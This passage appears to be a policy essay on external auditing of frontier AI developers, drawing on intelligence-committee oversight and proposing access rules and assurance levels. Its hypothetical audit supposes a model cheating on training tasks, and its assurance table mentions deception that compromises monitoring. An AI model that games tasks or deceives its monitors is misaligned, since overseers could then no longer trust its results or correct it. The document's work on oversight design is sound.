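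A leaked intelligence file can get an informant killed, while a leaked training method can enrich a competitor. Most commercial secrets also lose their value sooner than an informant's name does, so restrictions on them can be shorter. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared on-site evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems a reasonable condition for deep access. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, but this would show the company what its evaluators suspect.

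Governments both oversee AI developers and buy from them. A government that relies on a model for defence may hesitate to publish a damaging finding about it. It may also be secretive about its own testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework, despite reaching an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom of information lawsuit. Government testers therefore need overseers too, and the committees' experience applies to them with little change.

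### Eight rules for access

Overseers should get primary evidence and use briefings only as a guide to it, because the CIA's briefings understated even the number of its prisoners. The main objection is that the volume of material makes review slow. The Senate's study took more than three years, and a developer may release several models in that time. AI tools can do much of the reading, as they did at OpenAI, if auditors check samples of the work themselves.

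The overseer should also choose the sample, since OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the relevant activity. The company should supply a full index, from which the overseer picks some items at random and others on suspicion. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from a model's owner, just as the owner needs privacy from them. Companies can reasonably object that private searches would make theft easy to hide. An independent custodian could keep the log of what evaluators opened and examine it only if there were signs of a leak.

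Overseers should be able to interview staff at any level, because Britain's detainee inquiry ended early for lack of witnesses. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has less freedom. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees can tell outsiders what they're missing.

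A company's best argument for controlling interviews is that an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This safeguard is fair when records exist, but if an employee describes a decision that nobody wrote down, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by refusing to attest to it, although Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused.

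When a company refuses an overseer's request, a named person should put the refusal in writing and cite a ground from a published list, and the overseer should be able to appeal. Without a formal decision, the overseer has nothing to challenge, as the Senate committee found when the White House withheld documents from it. Companies may object that formal procedures encourage lawyers to refuse more, and that an appeal could last longer than the release schedule allows. A deadline of a few days would help. If the company missed it, the overseer could treat the silence as a refusal and report it. Appeals should go to a body outside the company, though it won't always side with the overseer. Germany's parliament went to court for the NSA's selectors and lost.

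Restrictions need end dates because they can otherwise last for years, as the restricted briefings on warrantless surveillance did. The 180-day review that Congress added for covert actions in 2010 is a possible model. Some information, such as a recipe for a pathogen, never becomes safe to publish, so the company should have a chance to justify renewing a restriction when it expires.

Overseers should be free to consult experts of their choice, a freedom Senator Rockefeller did not have. Companies need some way to screen these experts, because each one could leak information and many AI specialists have worked for a competitor or may soon. For example, Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. But a company could also use this power to exclude someone for being too good at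 finding faults. Rejecting an expert should therefore count as a refusal, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

Auditors should publish a statement of what they did not see. At OpenAI, a draft warning about missing transcripts led the company to collect more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the limits of its work was essential to the project. These statements could easily become boilerplate that protects the auditor without informing readers, so auditors should link each gap to the finding it weakens.

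The overseer also needs a protected budget, since Britain's committee shrank while the bodies it oversees grew. The money could come from a levy on developers, which an independent body would distribute for several years at a time. Guaranteed income might make auditors complacent, so that body would need to review their work and replace poor performers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That could pay for a lot of testing, but Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and neither company has to keep paying.

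### A request before a model's release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in eight weeks, under a law with these rules. An auditor wants to know whether the model learned to cheat on its tasks during training, and whether the company discarded tests that showed this, so the auditor requests training logs and safety-test results. The table shows how this case might go.

| Request | Company's answer | What happens next | What the auditor publishes |
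|---|---|---|---|
| An index of every safety test since training began | Provides a list of 400 | The auditor picks 60 tests, 40 of them at random | The total and the method of selection |
| Full results and transcripts for those 60 | Provides 57; refuses three that contain questions about making pathogens | No appeal; a security-cleared biologist reads the three in a secure room | The results, without the questions |
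| Training logs | Provides scores and monitoring alerts; refuses the settings that control how fast the model learns, as a trade secret | No appeal, because the auditor can answer the question without them | A statement that the auditor did not see the settings |
| 5,000 random transcripts from all stages of training | Refuses those from the last stage, because they would reveal a new training method | The auditor appeals and wins the right to read them on the company's premises, but not to copy them | How often the model cheated; the description of the method stays secret for 12 months unless the company justifies an extension |
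| Interviews with two engineers who ran the tests | Offers the head of safety instead | The auditor appeals and wins | What the engineers said, where records confirm it |

The auditor needs to choose some tests at random and others because they look suspicious. If 10 of the 400 tests had found serious cheating, a random sample of 40 would miss all 10 about one time in three. The auditor therefore uses the other 20 choices for suspicious tests, such as those that ended early.

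The head of research signs the refusal to share the last-stage transcripts. An outside panel, which includes a lawyer and two engineers with no ties to the company or its rivals, rules on the appeal within five working days. The panel accepts that the method is a trade secret, but finds that reading the transcripts on site would protect the secret.

One engineer then mentions a test that isn't in the index, in which the model cheated on 8 percent of tasks. The company says the scoring was faulty and produces a corrected result of 1 percent. The auditor checks a sample of the transcripts, finds the correction reasonable, and publishes both numbers, noting that the index was incomplete. The auditor can't tell whether the omission was deliberate. The regulator has to decide whether to allow the release, and it now knows that the company's list of tests was unreliable.

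Transluce's review at OpenAI is a close counterpart to the intelligence committees' oversight. Transluce's staff will see selected alignment tests, documents setting out OpenAI's case for safety, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The main difference is that OpenAI settles disputes over requests for more access, and Transluce can appeal only within OpenAI and its foundation.

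### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers how much they can rely on an audit. The levels combine the length of an audit with the depth of access. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it can find | What it could still miss |
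|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; company statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
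| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independently chosen teams | Small hidden training runs; selective disclosure | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

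The levels are partly meant to prevent what the proposal calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model that runs with broader permissions. Or the company might relax a filter after the audit, making the report out of date.

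The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January its authors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The invented request above corresponds roughly to AAL-2, the first level at which auditors see samples of training and testing logs.

The levels also fit the intelligence cases fairly well. When Britain's committee cleared the agencies over rendition in 2007, it relied largely on their own statements, as an AAL-1 auditor does. In a later inquiry, the committee read the original files, which is closer to AAL-2, and contradicted its earlier finding. Norway's committee can search most of the services' systems itself, which gives it some of the authority that AAL-3 would require.

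A company could misuse the labels by advertising "AAL-2" as a safety rating. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, and according to the proposal, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. Regulators should therefore require companies to publish the conclusion alongside the level.

### A few insiders or many outsiders?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have significant access. At the other, a large body of auditors has less access and more independence. OpenAI's November programme is near the embedded end. Apollo Research has six people there for four months. METR can set its own priorities while studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within agreed limits on access. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting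 models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less than an audit would.

Outside auditors have the advantage of numbers. Suppose each of five outside auditors has a 40 percent chance of finding a fault, and they work independently. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent, which is better than a single embedded team with an 80 percent chance. But this assumes the fault is visible from outside. If a model misbehaves only during training or on the company's internal systems, even fifty outsiders querying the released version will probably miss it.

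Embedded teams should therefore examine training, monitoring and internal use, while many independent auditors should test products that the public can already use. The embedded teams can reduce the auditors' work by publishing leads, such as the subjects on which a model often failed. Goyal and colleagues' experiments support matching an auditor's resources to the question.

Embedded evaluators may also become too close to their hosts. Bochel and Defty warn that privileged access can "seduce" members of intelligence committees, and this applies at least as much to evaluators who share a building with the company's researchers and hope to return. The company also chooses its evaluators. Constantin reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants assessors to work to. These can be useful, but an assessor who needs another invitation has a reason to follow them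 even when they are not.

Canada offers a better arrangement. Its review agency, NSIRA, is a public body separate from the intelligence service, CSIS. NSIRA staff worked inside CSIS under a legal right, and the agency continued to criticise CSIS. A public body could place evaluators inside AI companies on similar terms, rotate them every few years, and fund outside auditors to check some of their findings.

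### Would compulsion end voluntary candour?

Companies sometimes tell overseers more than any law requires. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies voluntarily shared their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. They might share much less if a regulator could demand this access. Lawyers would check every answer, and staff might stop writing down doubts that an auditor could later read.

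The intelligence cases give this objection some support, since NSIRA's legal right of access did not make Canada's signals agency, CSE, forthcoming. But voluntary disclosure has been unreliable too. British agencies seldom formally refused their committee's requests before 2013, yet a court case revealed documents the committee had never received. The CIA opened its records to Senate staff under threat of a subpoena. The EU's AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their incidents were insufficient.

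Voluntary promises can also weaken during negotiations. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The terms that emerged in November gave Transluce editorial control over its report, but within OpenAI's limits on what Transluce may disclose.

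There is no direct evidence yet of how compulsion would affect AI developers, because the European Commission's powers are only a few months old. The risk from compulsion seems greatest for conversations and smallest for records that a company needs anyway, such as training logs and test results. A law could compel companies to keep and disclose those records while protecting employees who speak in interviews, much as Britain's 2013 Act protects the committee's witnesses. Companies could still volunteer more information, and auditors could check it against the records.
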